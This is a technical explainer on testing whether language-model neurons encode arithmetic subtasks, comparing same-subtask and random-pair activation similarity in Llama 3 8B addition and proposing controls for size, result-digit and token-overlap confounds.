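# Testing whether neurons encode a shared subtask by comparing activation similarity with random pairs

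## What the test measures and what it is meant to show

The test is one way to check whether a group of neurons in a language model handles one step of a larger task. It compares how similarly those neurons respond to inputs that share the step and to inputs paired at random. For example, a person who adds 154 and 635 on paper does three small sums, one per column. If a language model also works column by column, some of its neurons might respond to the 1+6 in the hundreds place whatever the other digits are. Two prompts that share that step should then produce more similar activity in those neurons than two prompts picked at random. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, reported such a difference for Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on three-digit addition.

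### From text to activation vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or numbers. Llama 3 8B has a single token for a number such as 347, so the prompt "347 + 231 =" becomes four tokens. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. After the equals sign, it therefore has to produce the whole answer, 578, as one token instead of one digit at a time.

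The text passes through a stack of layers between input and output. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer adds to it. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the position of the equals sign can hold information about 347 and 231. The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, this block operates only on the current position, where it computes a new vector from the residual stream vector and adds the result back.

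The computation inside the block has two stages, with a hidden layer between them. A first matrix turns the residual stream vector x into another list of numbers, a nonlinear function φ acts on each number in that list, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector that fits the residual stream:

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

A neuron is one entry of the middle list, φ(W_in x + b_in), as *Emergent Specialization* (2025) also defines it. Its activation is the value of that entry for a particular input at a particular token position. Llama-family models use a gated variant of the block, in which each entry of the middle list is the product of two numbers, only one of which has gone through the nonlinear function. The neuron is then that product, taken just before the last matrix. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses this definition but also notes that "neuron"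 can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the network, so two papers that report on neurons may have measured different things.

The last matrix holds one fixed vector for each neuron. The block multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation and adds the sum to the residual stream (plus a constant, in models that have one). A neuron can affect the answer only through this sum.

An activation vector lists the values of a chosen set of neurons in one layer, at one token position, when the model runs on one input. Choosing 5,000 neurons gives a vector of 5,000 numbers.

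### Cosine similarity and the four steps

The usual measure of how alike two such vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if three neurons have activations a = (1, 2, 2) on one input and b = (2, 1, 2) on another, the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, both lengths are √9 = 3, and the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every entry of b doubles both the dot product and the length of b, so the cosine stays at 0.89. The cosine therefore depends on the proportions in which the neurons are active, not on the overall size of their activations. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular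 vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

The test then runs as follows.

1. Label every input by its subtask. For the hundreds place in addition the label is the pair of digits found there, so 154+635 and 137+611 both carry the label 1+6. Baeumel and colleagues keep the order of the digits, which makes 1+6 and 6+1 different subtasks even though the answer is the same.
2. Run the model on every input and record the activation vector, each time from the same neurons, layer and token position.
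3. Compute the cosine similarity of pairs of inputs that have the same label, and average it.
4. Do the same for pairs drawn at random from the same dataset, and subtract this average from the one in step 3.

The result of the subtraction is called the gap. The third step can't be interpreted without the fourth. In one layer, Baeumel and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.84, on a scale that ends at 1, between prompts with the same units-digit sum, measured in the neurons they had linked to the units digit. Random pairs averaged 0.72 in the same neurons. Most of the similarity was therefore present without any shared step, and only the remaining 0.12 can be evidence of one.

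For example, suppose that one input activates only the first of two neurons and another input activates only the second, so that the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0. If we include a third neuron that has the value 3 for every input, the vectors become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their cosine rises to 9/10, although the inputs are no more alike than before. Low values can mislead in the other direction. In *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, a brain-imaging study, responses to the same stimulus correlated at only 0.10 in one region. Responses to different stimuli correlated at 0.04, and the researchers took the difference as a sign that the region distinguished the stimuli.

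What the gap measures can be stated exactly. Scale every activation vector to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is simply their dot product. Let m_c be the average of the scaled vectors for subtask c, and m the average over the whole dataset. When two vectors come from independent draws, their dot product averages out to the dot product of the two means. Same-subtask pairs therefore have an expected similarity of ‖m_c‖² and random pairs one of ‖m‖². If each subtask supplies pairs in proportion to its share p_c of the inputs, then

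expected gap = Σ p_c ‖m_c‖² − ‖m‖² = Σ p_c ‖m_c − m‖²

The gap is the average squared distance between the subtasks' mean vectors and the overall mean. With pairs weighted in this way, only sampling error can make it negative. It does not reflect differences between subtasks in the length of their activation vectors, or in how widely those vectors scatter around the same mean.

### Where the comparison comes from

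Neuroscientists were making this kind of comparison well before language models existed. Around 2000 they disagreed about how the part of the human brain that recognises objects was organised. Some thought it contained small areas specialised for particular categories, such as faces, while others thought every category had its own pattern of activity spread across a wide stretch of cortex. To decide between these views, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. They split each person's scanning runs into even and odd runs and measured, for each half, how strongly every small volume of brain tissue responded to each category.

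Before correlating the halves, they subtracted each volume's average response to all the categories, which removed much of what the patterns had in common. They then correlated, for example, the pattern for chairs on even runs with the pattern for chairs on odd runs (a within-category correlation) and with the pattern for shoes on odd runs (a between-category correlation). They counted the category as correctly identified when the within-category correlation was higher. This happened in 96% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

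The method remains in use in brain imaging. *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation* applies it alongside a trained classifier, because a classifier weights measurements by how informative they are, while a correlation treats them all equally. Cosine similarity also has the advantage of needing no training, but it doesn't weight neurons quite equally, because those with large activations dominate the dot product.

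Haxby and colleagues split their data into halves because the brain's response to a picture, and the scanner's reading of it, vary from one showing to the next. A language model, however, computes the same activations each time it receives the same prompt, so comparing two runs is uninformative. The pairs must instead be different prompts that share one step, and anything else they share also contributes to the measured similarity.

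The random-pair baseline has a more direct precedent in language modelling. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a model's internal vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. For ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity between vectors of the same word in different sentences. He pointed out that an average of 0.95 would still mean that context matters a lot if two words chosen at random had an average similarity of 0.99, because the word would then resemble itself less than it resembled an arbitrary other word. He therefore computed the average similarity of randomly sampled words in each layer and subtracted it from the same-word average for that layer.

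Subtracting the similarity of random pairs can change the conclusion. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar to each other than randomly chosen words. The raw similarities were high throughout and would have hidden this. His adjusted measure has the same form as the gap, except that it concerns the same word rather than the same subtask. He also compared the representations that whole layers produce for a word, whereas Baeumel and colleagues compared the activations of selected neurons inside the MLP blocks.

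### Three claims about encoding

Researchers who find that activations are more similar for pairs that share a subtask than for random pairs tend to say that the neurons encode the subtask. This can mean that the activations carry information about the subtask, that the neurons are specific to it, or that the model uses them to perform it. The test directly addresses the first claim, but its results only suggest the other two.

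Activations carry information about a subtask if someone who saw only the activations could guess the subtask better than chance. If the activations were unrelated to the subtask, every subtask would have the same mean vector and the expected gap would be zero. A gap too large to be explained by sampling error is therefore good evidence that the activations carry this information. Because of the blind spot described above, activations can also carry it without producing a gap.

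The test can detect information about features other than the one the researcher had in mind. *No Evidence for Automatic Remapping of Stimulus Features or Location*, a study that uses the method of Haxby and colleagues on faces and houses, states that distinguishable patterns imply information about the features that differ between the two kinds of picture. For example, in addition without carrying, every problem with 1+6 in the hundreds place has an answer between 700 and 799. Neurons that tracked only the approximate size of the answer would therefore produce a gap in similarity for that subtask without encoding either digit.

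Specificity is a stronger claim because it also concerns what the neurons do not respond to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes monosemantic neurons, which activate for exactly one feature, from polysemantic ones, which activate for several unrelated features. Either kind can produce a gap. The brain data also show that a region can respond most to one thing and carry information about many others. When Haxby and colleagues looked only at the cortex that responded most strongly to faces, the patterns there still identified the category being viewed with 83% accuracy, averaged over all eight categories.

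In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a single artificial network on six categories of photographs. Pattern analyses of one of its layers agreed with the results of two brain-imaging studies that contradict each other, one of them by Haxby and colleagues. Because one known system can produce both sets of results, the results do not reveal which kind of organisation lies behind them. For addition, a minimal check on specificity is to take the neurons supposedly devoted to the units digit, relabel the same activation vectors by their tens digits and compute the gap again. A gap of similar size would count against the claim that these neurons are specific to the units digit.

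The claim about use concerns what happens downstream of the neurons. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a criterion that Harding proposed in 2023, that a system represents a property only if it uses the information its activations carry about that property to perform the task. *Use and usability* (2026) raises the corresponding worry about brains, that information that never leaves one area would play no part in explaining behaviour.

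A transformer neuron's activation might differ reliably between 1+6 and 2+6 while the vector it adds to the residual stream has no effect on any later layer or on the output. The gap would be just as large if the neuron were indispensable, because the test doesn't measure the output. Interpretability research has faced this problem before. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers between 2016 and 2019 trained simple classifiers on model activations and catalogued much of the information present there. The survey still urges researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

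Evidence that a model uses what its neurons encode requires changing the activations and observing what the model then does. One way to do this is an interchange intervention, which replaces activations in one run of the model with those from a run on another input. Baeumel and colleagues based their causal claim on such interventions. Their supplementary experiments include the similarity comparison, which they describe as additional evidence for processing specific to each digit position.

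## A worked case: three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B

Baeumel and colleagues proposed that Llama 3 8B adds three-digit numbers column by column, using separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They call these groups digit-position-specific circuits. Their paper came out as a preprint in August 2025 and in conference proceedings that December. The similarity experiment takes up only a short section and a table.

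### The hypothesis

According to Baeumel and colleagues, Levy and Geva found in 2024 that classifiers trained on a language model's internal states could recover each digit of a number but could not directly recover its exact value. Baeumel and colleagues built on this finding by asking whether models also calculate digit by digit.

Whether a model has a separate group of neurons for each digit may depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so the first token it has to produce after "347 + 231 =" is just the 5 of 578. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons in this model that met their criterion for a units group, while the hundreds group contained 70–90% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. Llama 3 8B has to produce all three digits in one token, which makes it a better model for testing whether three separate groups exist.

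If the hypothesis is right, the units neurons should respond similarly to prompts that share a units subtask, and they should ignore the other columns. Two prompts that share only their hundreds subtask should then activate the units neurons no more similarly than a random pair does. The similarity experiment covers pairs that share the digit a group is supposed to handle, but not pairs that share a different digit.

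### Prompts and pairs

The paper's addition dataset contains 1,000 one-shot prompts, each showing the model one solved addition before the one it has to complete. No column adds up to more than 9, so there are no carries, and each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in its own column. If carries were allowed, the tens subtask 4 + 1 would produce a 5 in some prompts and a 6 in others, such as 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12 and a 1 is carried.

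Leaving out carries also keeps every answer below 1,000, so each answer is a single token. Llama 3 8B has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) points out. Without carries, however, the similarity results apply only to sums in which the columns do not affect one another.

Baeumel and colleagues selected a group of neurons for each digit position by their high Fisher scores at that position. They then computed the cosine similarity of each group's activations for pairs of prompts that share a subtask at that position, such as 154+635 and 137+611, which both add 1 and 6 in the hundreds place. For the baseline, they measured 5,000 random pairs in the same neurons. A single baseline for the whole layer would have been inadequate because the groups differ in how similar their activations are for unrelated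 prompts. In layer 17, random pairs have an average similarity of 0.59 in the units neurons and 0.51 in the hundreds neurons.

The paper does not give the number of same-subtask prompt pairs, but it can be estimated from the design. The units and tens places each have 55 possible subtasks, one for each ordered pair of digits from 0 to 9 that adds up to at most 9. The hundreds place has 36, because neither digit can be 0. If the 1,000 prompts are an even sample of all such sums, each units subtask occurs in about 18 prompts and each hundreds subtask in about 28. The dataset would then contain roughly 9,000 prompt pairs with the same units subtask and 14,000 with the same hundreds subtask.

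The same count implies that about 1 in 55 random pairs, or about 90 of the 5,000, would share their units subtask by chance. Including these pairs makes the gap about 2% smaller than it would be if the baseline contained only pairs with different subtasks, which is too little to matter here.

### The results

The published table covers layers 15 to 24, starting around where information about the operands reaches the last token position (layer 15 or 16, depending on the dataset). Four of the ten layers are enough to show the pattern. The last column, the gap, is the difference between the two published averages.

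| Layer | Digit position | Same-subtask pairs | Random pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Units | 0.84 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 15 | Tens | 0.83 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 15 | Hundreds | 0.87 | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 17 | Units | 0.76 | 0.59 ± 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 17 | Tens | 0.73 | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 17 | Hundreds | 0.76 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 21 | Units | 0.72 | 0.52 ± 0.12 | 0.20 |
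| 21 | Tens | 0.70 | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 21 | Hundreds | 0.74 | 0.46 ± 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 24 | Units | 0.58 | 0.34 ± 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 24 | Tens | 0.53 | 0.34 ± 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 24 | Hundreds | 0.52 | 0.31 ± 0.27 | 0.21 |

The gap is positive in all ten layers and at all three positions, ranging from 0.10 to 0.32. Same-subtask pairs become less similar with depth. In the units neurons, their average similarity falls from 0.84 in layer 15 to 0.58 in layer 24, but the average for random pairs falls further, from 0.72 to 0.34, so the gap doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. The drop in same-subtask similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that the neurons lose track of the units digits.

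The gap doesn't grow steadily. The units gap reaches 0.19 in layer 18 and drops back to 0.14 in layer 20, while the gap in the hundreds neurons peaks at 0.32 in layer 22 and then shrinks to 0.21. A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a later layer holds more information about the subtask, because the baseline limits how large the gap can be. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a baseline of 0.72 limits the gap to 0.28, while a baseline of 0.34 allows a gap of up to 0.66.

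The standard deviations measure how much similarity varies among random pairs, not the uncertainty of the average, which is much smaller with 5,000 pairs. They help to judge how far a typical same-subtask pair stands out. In the units neurons, the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations in layer 15 and 1.6 in layer 24, so by this measure it barely grows. In the hundreds neurons of layer 24, the gap of 0.21 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27, so many random pairs must be more similar than the average pair that shares a hundreds subtask.

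Baeumel and colleagues had expected high similarity between same-subtask pairs. They treat the result only as additional evidence, alongside interventions that mainly changed the targeted digit. The table supports this modest claim insofar as the gap has a consistent sign. In the text, they highlight the similarity of 0.84 for units in layer 15, which is the highest in the units column but comes from the layer with the smallest units gap.

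### What the neurons in a group respond to

A similarity gap for the subtask 1+6 can appear even if no neuron recognises 1+6. Baeumel and colleagues plotted average activation against the digits of the two operands for each of the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each group and layer. One units neuron in layer 19 responded to even answers. Another, in layer 15, responded when the second operand ended in 2. A hundreds neuron in layer 23 responded to answers between 900 and 999.

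These patterns resemble the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described in 2024, in which many neurons each follow a simple rule and jointly produce the answer. According to Naganna and colleagues, a neuron may respond to a range of values, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits or identical operands, among other things. On this account, a model could do arithmetic without an orderly procedure for each column. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the two accounts are compatible, because a rule about remainders may reflect sensitivity to the units digit, and a rule about ranges sensitivity to the hundreds digit. They describe their inspection of individual neurons as preliminary.

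The similarity experiment can't show which of the two accounts is correct. For example, a neuron might respond only to even answers. Two prompts with the same units subtask always have both answers even or both odd, while random pairs do so about half the time. A group of such neurons would therefore show a gap for every units subtask, but its activations would not distinguish 1+5 from 2+6. Neurons with different rules could distinguish them jointly, but the average similarity does not show how finely the group distinguishes subtasks.

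### Activations or sub-updates

The paper describes the measured vectors in two ways. The text speaks of the activations of MLP neurons, while the table's caption speaks of "MLP sub-updates". These can be different things, because a neuron's activation reaches the residual stream only after multiplying the neuron's fixed vector. For a group of neurons G, the contribution to the residual stream on input x is

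u(x) = Σ_{i∈G} h_i(x) v_i

where h_i(x) is the activation of neuron i and v_i is its vector. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, use "update" for what an attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. By that usage, a sub-update would be the part of the addition that comes from one neuron, h_i(x) v_i, or from a group, u(x).

Comparing a group's activations can give a very different similarity from comparing its contributions. Suppose a group has two neurons with activations (3, 2) on one input and (2, 3) on another. The cosine of the activation vectors is 12/13, or about 0.92. If the two neurons have opposite fixed vectors, v and −v, the group contributes 3v − 2v = v on the first input and 2v − 3v = −v on the second, so the cosine of the contributions is −1. Conversely, activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but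 if both neurons have the same fixed vector, the group's contributions on the two inputs are identical.

A researcher could also keep each neuron's weighted vector separate and compare the whole collection. The cosine would then be close to the activation cosine, but neurons with longer fixed vectors would count more.

The table more likely shows activations than contributions to the residual stream, because the description of the procedure and the definition of the Fisher score that Baeumel and colleagues used to choose the neurons both refer to activations. If it does show contributions, its gaps concern what the neurons pass on to later layers rather than how they respond to the input. A replication can record the activations once and calculate the gaps both ways.

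### Information missing from the paper

The table gives a standard deviation for random pairs but none for same-subtask pairs. An average of 0.84 could mean that nearly every units subtask has a similarity close to 0.84, or that half reach 0.96 while the rest stay at the random level of 0.72. The hypothesis would then fail for half of the subtasks, but the table would look the same. The paper also doesn't specify whether the average weights pairs or subtasks equally. If it weights pairs equally, a subtask with twice as many prompts counts about four times as much.

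The similarity table lists Fisher-score thresholds of 0.6 for the units group and 0.5 for the tens group, but an appendix footnote gives the best thresholds as 0.5 for units and 0.6 for tens. One pair is probably an error. Because the threshold determines which neurons enter the vector, a replication should try both pairs.

Baeumel and colleagues report no significance test for the gap. All thirty gaps are positive, which is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. However, the thirty results are not independent, because the ten layers process the same prompts and each layer builds on the output of earlier layers.

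The comparison also lacks pairs matched for answer size, which is a more serious omission. The sums 154+635 and 137+611 share the hundreds subtask 1+6, but their answers, 789 and 748, are also close together. The sum 533+214 has a different hundreds subtask, 5+2, but its answer, 747, is about as far from 789 as 748 is. If the hundreds neurons respond to the digits 1 and 6, then 154+635 should resemble 137+611 more than it resembles 533+214. If they respond only to the size of the answer, the two similarities should be about equal. A random pair usually differs in both subtask and answer size, so the published baseline can't separate these explanations.

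The paper also gives no similarities for pairs that share a digit other than the one assigned to the group. Of the nine combinations of neuron group and digit position, the table contains only the three in which they match. The hypothesis of separate groups depends equally on the other six, where the gap should be close to zero. Baeumel and colleagues report that the groups have few neurons in common, especially at strict thresholds. But a neuron in the units group that misses the threshold for the tens group may still respond weakly to the tens digits, and many such responses could add up to a clear gap for pairs that share a tens subtask.

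## Choosing pairs that differ only in the subtask

Same-subtask pairs can share operand size as well as answer size. For example, two additions with the hundreds subtask 1+6 both have a first operand between 100 and 199 and a second operand between 600 and 699. Either property could make neurons respond more similarly to the two additions than to a random pair.

A confound is a property that accompanies the subtask and could raise the similarity by itself. Researchers can control for a confound with matched pairs, whose two inputs share the confound but not the subtask. If the neurons encode the subtask, same-subtask pairs should have more similar activations than both random pairs and matched pairs. In arithmetic, the main confounds are numerical size, the digit that the subtask produces, and token overlap.

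### How many pairs a dataset offers

A dataset of 1,000 prompts contains 499,500 pairs. If the prompts are sampled evenly from all three-digit sums without carries, about 9,100 of these pairs share a units subtask and about 13,900 share a hundreds subtask.

The units and tens places each have 55 possible subtasks and the hundreds place has 36, so the chance that a random pair differs in all three is (54/55)² × (35/36), or 0.94. About 6% of random pairs therefore share at least one subtask, or roughly 300 of the 5,000 pairs in Baeumel and colleagues' baseline. About 500 of the 13,900 same-hundreds pairs also share their units or tens subtask. Dropping both groups removes few pairs, and every remaining same-hundreds pair then shares only the hundreds subtask.

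These counts overstate the amount of evidence, because each prompt appears in 999 pairs. But there are still enough pairs for a researcher to be selective.

### Numerical size

Under the same assumption of even sampling, the answers differ by 225 on average in a random pair but by only 28 in a same-hundreds pair. Neurons that encode only the size of the answer could therefore easily produce a gap in activation similarity between the two kinds of pairs.

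Without carries, the units digits barely affect the size of the answer. The answers of same-units pairs also differ by 225 on average, and those of same-tens pairs differ by 221. Numerical size could explain much of the gap that Baeumel and colleagues found in the hundreds neurons, but not the gaps in the units and tens neurons.

Size is a plausible explanation. According to Baeumel and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two separate pathways, one that estimates the answer's approximate size and one that calculates its units digit. If Llama 3 8B does something similar, its "hundreds neurons" might belong to a pathway that estimates size rather than one that adds hundreds digits.

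To match pairs on size, a researcher has to decide how to measure it. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the edit distance, the number of digits that have to change to turn one number into the other. The other was a measure of relative size, which for positive numbers comes to

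d(x, y) = 1 − (smaller number / larger number)

By this measure, 748 and 789 are 0.05 apart, while 473 and 789 are 0.40 apart. Relative size alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced relative size with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined figure fell to 57%.

Marjieh and colleagues asked models to rate the similarity of numbers and did not measure activations during addition. They suggest that relative size may matter more outside strictly mathematical settings, since other researchers found that models represent numbers on a linear scale when adding. A careful design matches pairs on both the difference and the ratio between numbers.

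### Matched pairs for one addition

The table compares 154+635 = 789 with four other additions. None of them matches it in any tens or units digit, so any similarity in the hundreds neurons should come from the hundreds place or from numerical size. The last column gives the expected number of such pairs among 1,000 evenly sampled prompts.

| Compared with 154+635 = 789 | Hundreds subtask | In common with 1+6 | Difference between answers | Expected pairs |
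|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137+611 = 748 | 1+6 | Both digits, in the same order | 41 | 13,900 |
| 622+151 = 773 | 6+1 | Both digits, swapped | 16 | 12,300 |
| 342+426 = 768 | 3+4 | Only the result, 7 | 21 | 52,400 |
| 121+352 = 473 | 1+3 | Only the first digit | 316 | 64,800 |

The most important comparison is between 137+611 and 342+426. If their activations are about equally similar to those for 154+635, the hundreds neurons respond to the answer's hundreds digit or its approximate size, regardless of which digits were added. The neurons might still help produce the hundreds digit, but they would not encode the subtask 1+6. If the activations for 137+611 are clearly more similar, the size of the answer can't be the reason, because 748 is about twice as far from 789 as 768 is.

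The swapped pair shows whether order matters. If 622+151 is as similar as 137+611, the neurons respond the same way to 1+6 and 6+1, perhaps because they represent the addition itself. Baeumel and colleagues would then not have needed to count the two as different subtasks. If the swapped pair is no more similar than 342+426, the neurons probably respond to a 1 in the first operand and a 6 in the second.

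The additions 121+352 and 154+635 share only the hundreds digit of the first operand. If such pairs have more similar activations than random pairs, some of the neurons respond to a single operand digit. A group containing only such neurons, some for the first operand and some for the second, would also make pairs that share 1+6 more similar than random pairs, without combining the two digits.

It is possible to measure how much of the gap depends on the combination. Scale every activation vector to length 1, as in the formula for the expected gap, and suppose that every first digit a occurs equally often with every second digit b. The mean vector for the subtask a+b can then be written as

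m_ab = m + f_a + g_b + h_ab

where m is the overall mean, f_a is the average effect of the first digit, g_b that of the second, and h_ab whatever depends on the two together. Pairs that agree in the first digit, with their second digits drawn independently, have an expected gap equal to the average of ‖f_a‖². The same holds for the second digit and g_b. Pairs that agree in both digits have an expected gap equal to the sum of all three averages, so

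gap(both digits) − gap(first digit) − gap(second digit) = average of ‖h_ab‖²

If the result is close to zero, the neurons respond to each digit separately. For example, if the gap is 0.10 for the first digit, 0.08 for the second and 0.18 for both, the result is 0.18 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0. Scaling the vectors to length 1 can alone produce a small positive value, so only a substantial one is evidence that the neurons respond to the combination of digits.

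Sums without carries don't meet the equal-frequency condition, because 1 can be added to 8 without a carry but 5 can't. Using only the digits 1 to 4 in the hundreds place of both operands avoids this and leaves 16 subtasks, all without carries.

### How much of the gap comes from the result digit

The comparison with 342+426 also makes it possible to split the published gap into two parts. Suppose we compute a third average similarity, for all pairs whose answers have the same hundreds digit, whether or not they share the subtask. The gap is then the sum of two differences:

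gap = (same result digit − random) + (same subtask − same result digit)

The first difference is the part of the gap that the answer's hundreds digit would explain, and the second reflects which digits produced that digit. If all three averages give each result digit the same weight, the expected value of the second difference is zero or more, for the same reason that the gap's is.

In layer 17, for example, Baeumel and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.76 in the hundreds neurons for same-subtask pairs and 0.51 for random pairs. If pairs with the same result digit averaged 0.70 (a made-up figure, since the paper doesn't report one), the result digit would account for 0.19 of the 0.25 gap, leaving only 0.06 as evidence about the operand digits.

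Several findings suggest that the first part could be large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later relative of Llama 3 8B, adds numbers from 0 to 99. It found one neuron whose activation is highly predictive of the sum's units digit, another for its tens digit, and a third for whether the sum is odd or even. All three could activate the same way on 1+6 and 3+4, since both sums are 7.

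In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, Qwen3-4B, while it added three ten-digit numbers. In the last layer, the model's internal states formed ten clusters, one for each digit it could write next. When the model made a mistake, its state had typically drifted towards the cluster of a neighbouring digit, such as from 1 towards 2. Within each cluster, however, states for the same digit also separated according to the carry from the column to the right.

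Wen and colleagues looked at the residual stream in the last layer, where a model is about to choose its next token and one would expect that token to dominate. The result digit may matter less in the middle layers that Baeumel and colleagues studied. Wen and colleagues' finding still shows why the mere existence of a difference between same-subtask pairs and same-result pairs is weak evidence, and why the size of that difference should be reported next to the size of the whole gap.

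In the units place, where numerical size plays almost no part, the main things to control are the result digit and its parity. The units subtask in 154+635 is 4+5 = 9. The addition 212+347 = 559 has the same units digit, but from 2+7, while 202+311 = 513 has a different units digit that is also odd. If the units neurons respond only to parity, their activations for both additions should be as similar to those for 154+635 as their activations for an addition that repeats 4+5. If they respond to the full units digit, this should be true only of 212+347.

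### The boundary test

Comparing problems whose answers share a hundreds digit can't distinguish a neuron that encodes that digit from one that encodes the answer's approximate size, because three-digit answers with the same hundreds digit are always less than 100 apart. Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, describe one neuron as responding both to results from 900 to 999 and to a hundreds digit of 9, which are equivalent for three-digit answers.

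Additions with answers on either side of a multiple of 100 can help show whether the hundreds neurons respond to digits or to the approximate size of the answer. For example, 101+600 = 701 shares its hundreds subtask, 1+6, with 154+635 = 789, although the two answers are 88 apart. The answer to 242+457 is 699, only 2 away from 701, but its hundreds subtask is 2+4. The neurons' activations for 101+600 should be more similar to those for 154+635 if they respond to digits, and to those for 242+457 if they respond to approximate size.

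Marjieh and colleagues used the same idea to test behaviour. They told models that an experiment needed a concentration of, say, 785 parts per million, and that the two available test tubes contained 685 and 791. 791 is much closer in size, but 685 shares more digits with 785. In three-digit cases like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did. A Llama model can evidently be sensitive to both digits and size, so the boundary test may well give an intermediate result.

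A result in favour of digits could also be explained by operand size. The operands 101 and 600 differ from 154 and 635 by 53 and 35, but from 242 and 457 by 141 and 143. Neurons that tracked the approximate size of the operands would therefore also respond to 101+600 more like 154+635 than like 242+457. This is a realistic possibility, since Naganna and colleagues note that the simple rules found in arithmetic neurons, including those for a numerical range, can apply to the operands as well as the result.

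A stricter version closes the loophole by placing the operands near a boundary too:

- The reference addition is 201+498 = 699, with the hundreds subtask 2+4.
- The addition 263+412 = 675 has the same hundreds subtask, but its operands are 62 and 86 away.
- The addition 197+501 = 698 has a different hundreds subtask, 1+5, but its operands are only 4 and 3 away.

Here the size of the operands and the size of the answer both favour 197+501, while the answer's hundreds digit is 6 in all three additions. If the hundreds neurons still respond to 201+498 more as they do to 263+412, they must be sensitive to the hundreds digits of the operands. Testing whether they combine those digits requires the calculation with h_ab. If 197+501 is more similar, we can't tell from this test whether the size of the operands or the size of the answer is responsible.

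One set of three additions is weak evidence, because the other digits also affect the activations. A researcher should average over many sets and include different boundaries. An existing dataset will rarely contain enough suitable sets. In an even sample of sums without carries, for example, only about 18 answers in 1,000 have a 0 in the tens place, as 701 does. Writing the additions for this purpose is easier, since the model will process any prompt.

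### Token overlap and the prompt template

Two prompts can also produce similar activations because they share tokens. How much this matters depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. In Llama 3 8B, 154 and 137 are different tokens, so two prompts with the hundreds subtask 1+6 share a number token only if they share an entire operand. This happens in about 3.2% of same-hundreds pairs, compared with 0.5% of random pairs, and those pairs are easy to exclude.

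Gemma 2 9B represents every digit as a separate token, so two prompts that share the subtask 1+6 always have the same two tokens at the same positions. Including chance matches in the other digits, pairs with the same hundreds digits match in 2.5 of the six operand digits on average, compared with 0.8 for random pairs. We can't remove this overlap by choosing different same-subtask pairs, because the two shared tokens are the subtask.

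However, a matched pair can have the same amount of overlap without sharing a subtask. The additions 154+635 and 122+431 have the same hundreds digit in the first operand and the same tens digit in the second, but differ in all three subtasks. They share two digit tokens, as do 154+635 and 137+611. If both pairs are equally similar in the hundreds neurons, token overlap is enough to explain the gap.

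Giving each whole number its own token doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a model can still learn that 331 and 231 look alike in writing. All six models that Marjieh and colleagues tested had a single token for each number up to 999, and edit distance still helped predict their ratings. A simple linear readout could also recover edit distance from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons could therefore respond similarly to 154 and 137 because both begin with a 1, whether or not the model has to add anything.

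One way to check this is to keep the digits and change the operation. The subtractions 689−154 and 637−111 both have a 6 and a 1 in the hundreds place, and neither requires borrowing. If the neurons selected for addition show as large a gap between such pairs and random subtraction pairs as they do for addition, they probably respond to the presence of the digits rather than to their addition. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for addition with the corresponding 100 for subtraction. The overlap averaged 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. This suggests that which neurons are most sensitive depends on the operation, but it doesn't show how the many lower-scoring neurons in each group behave.

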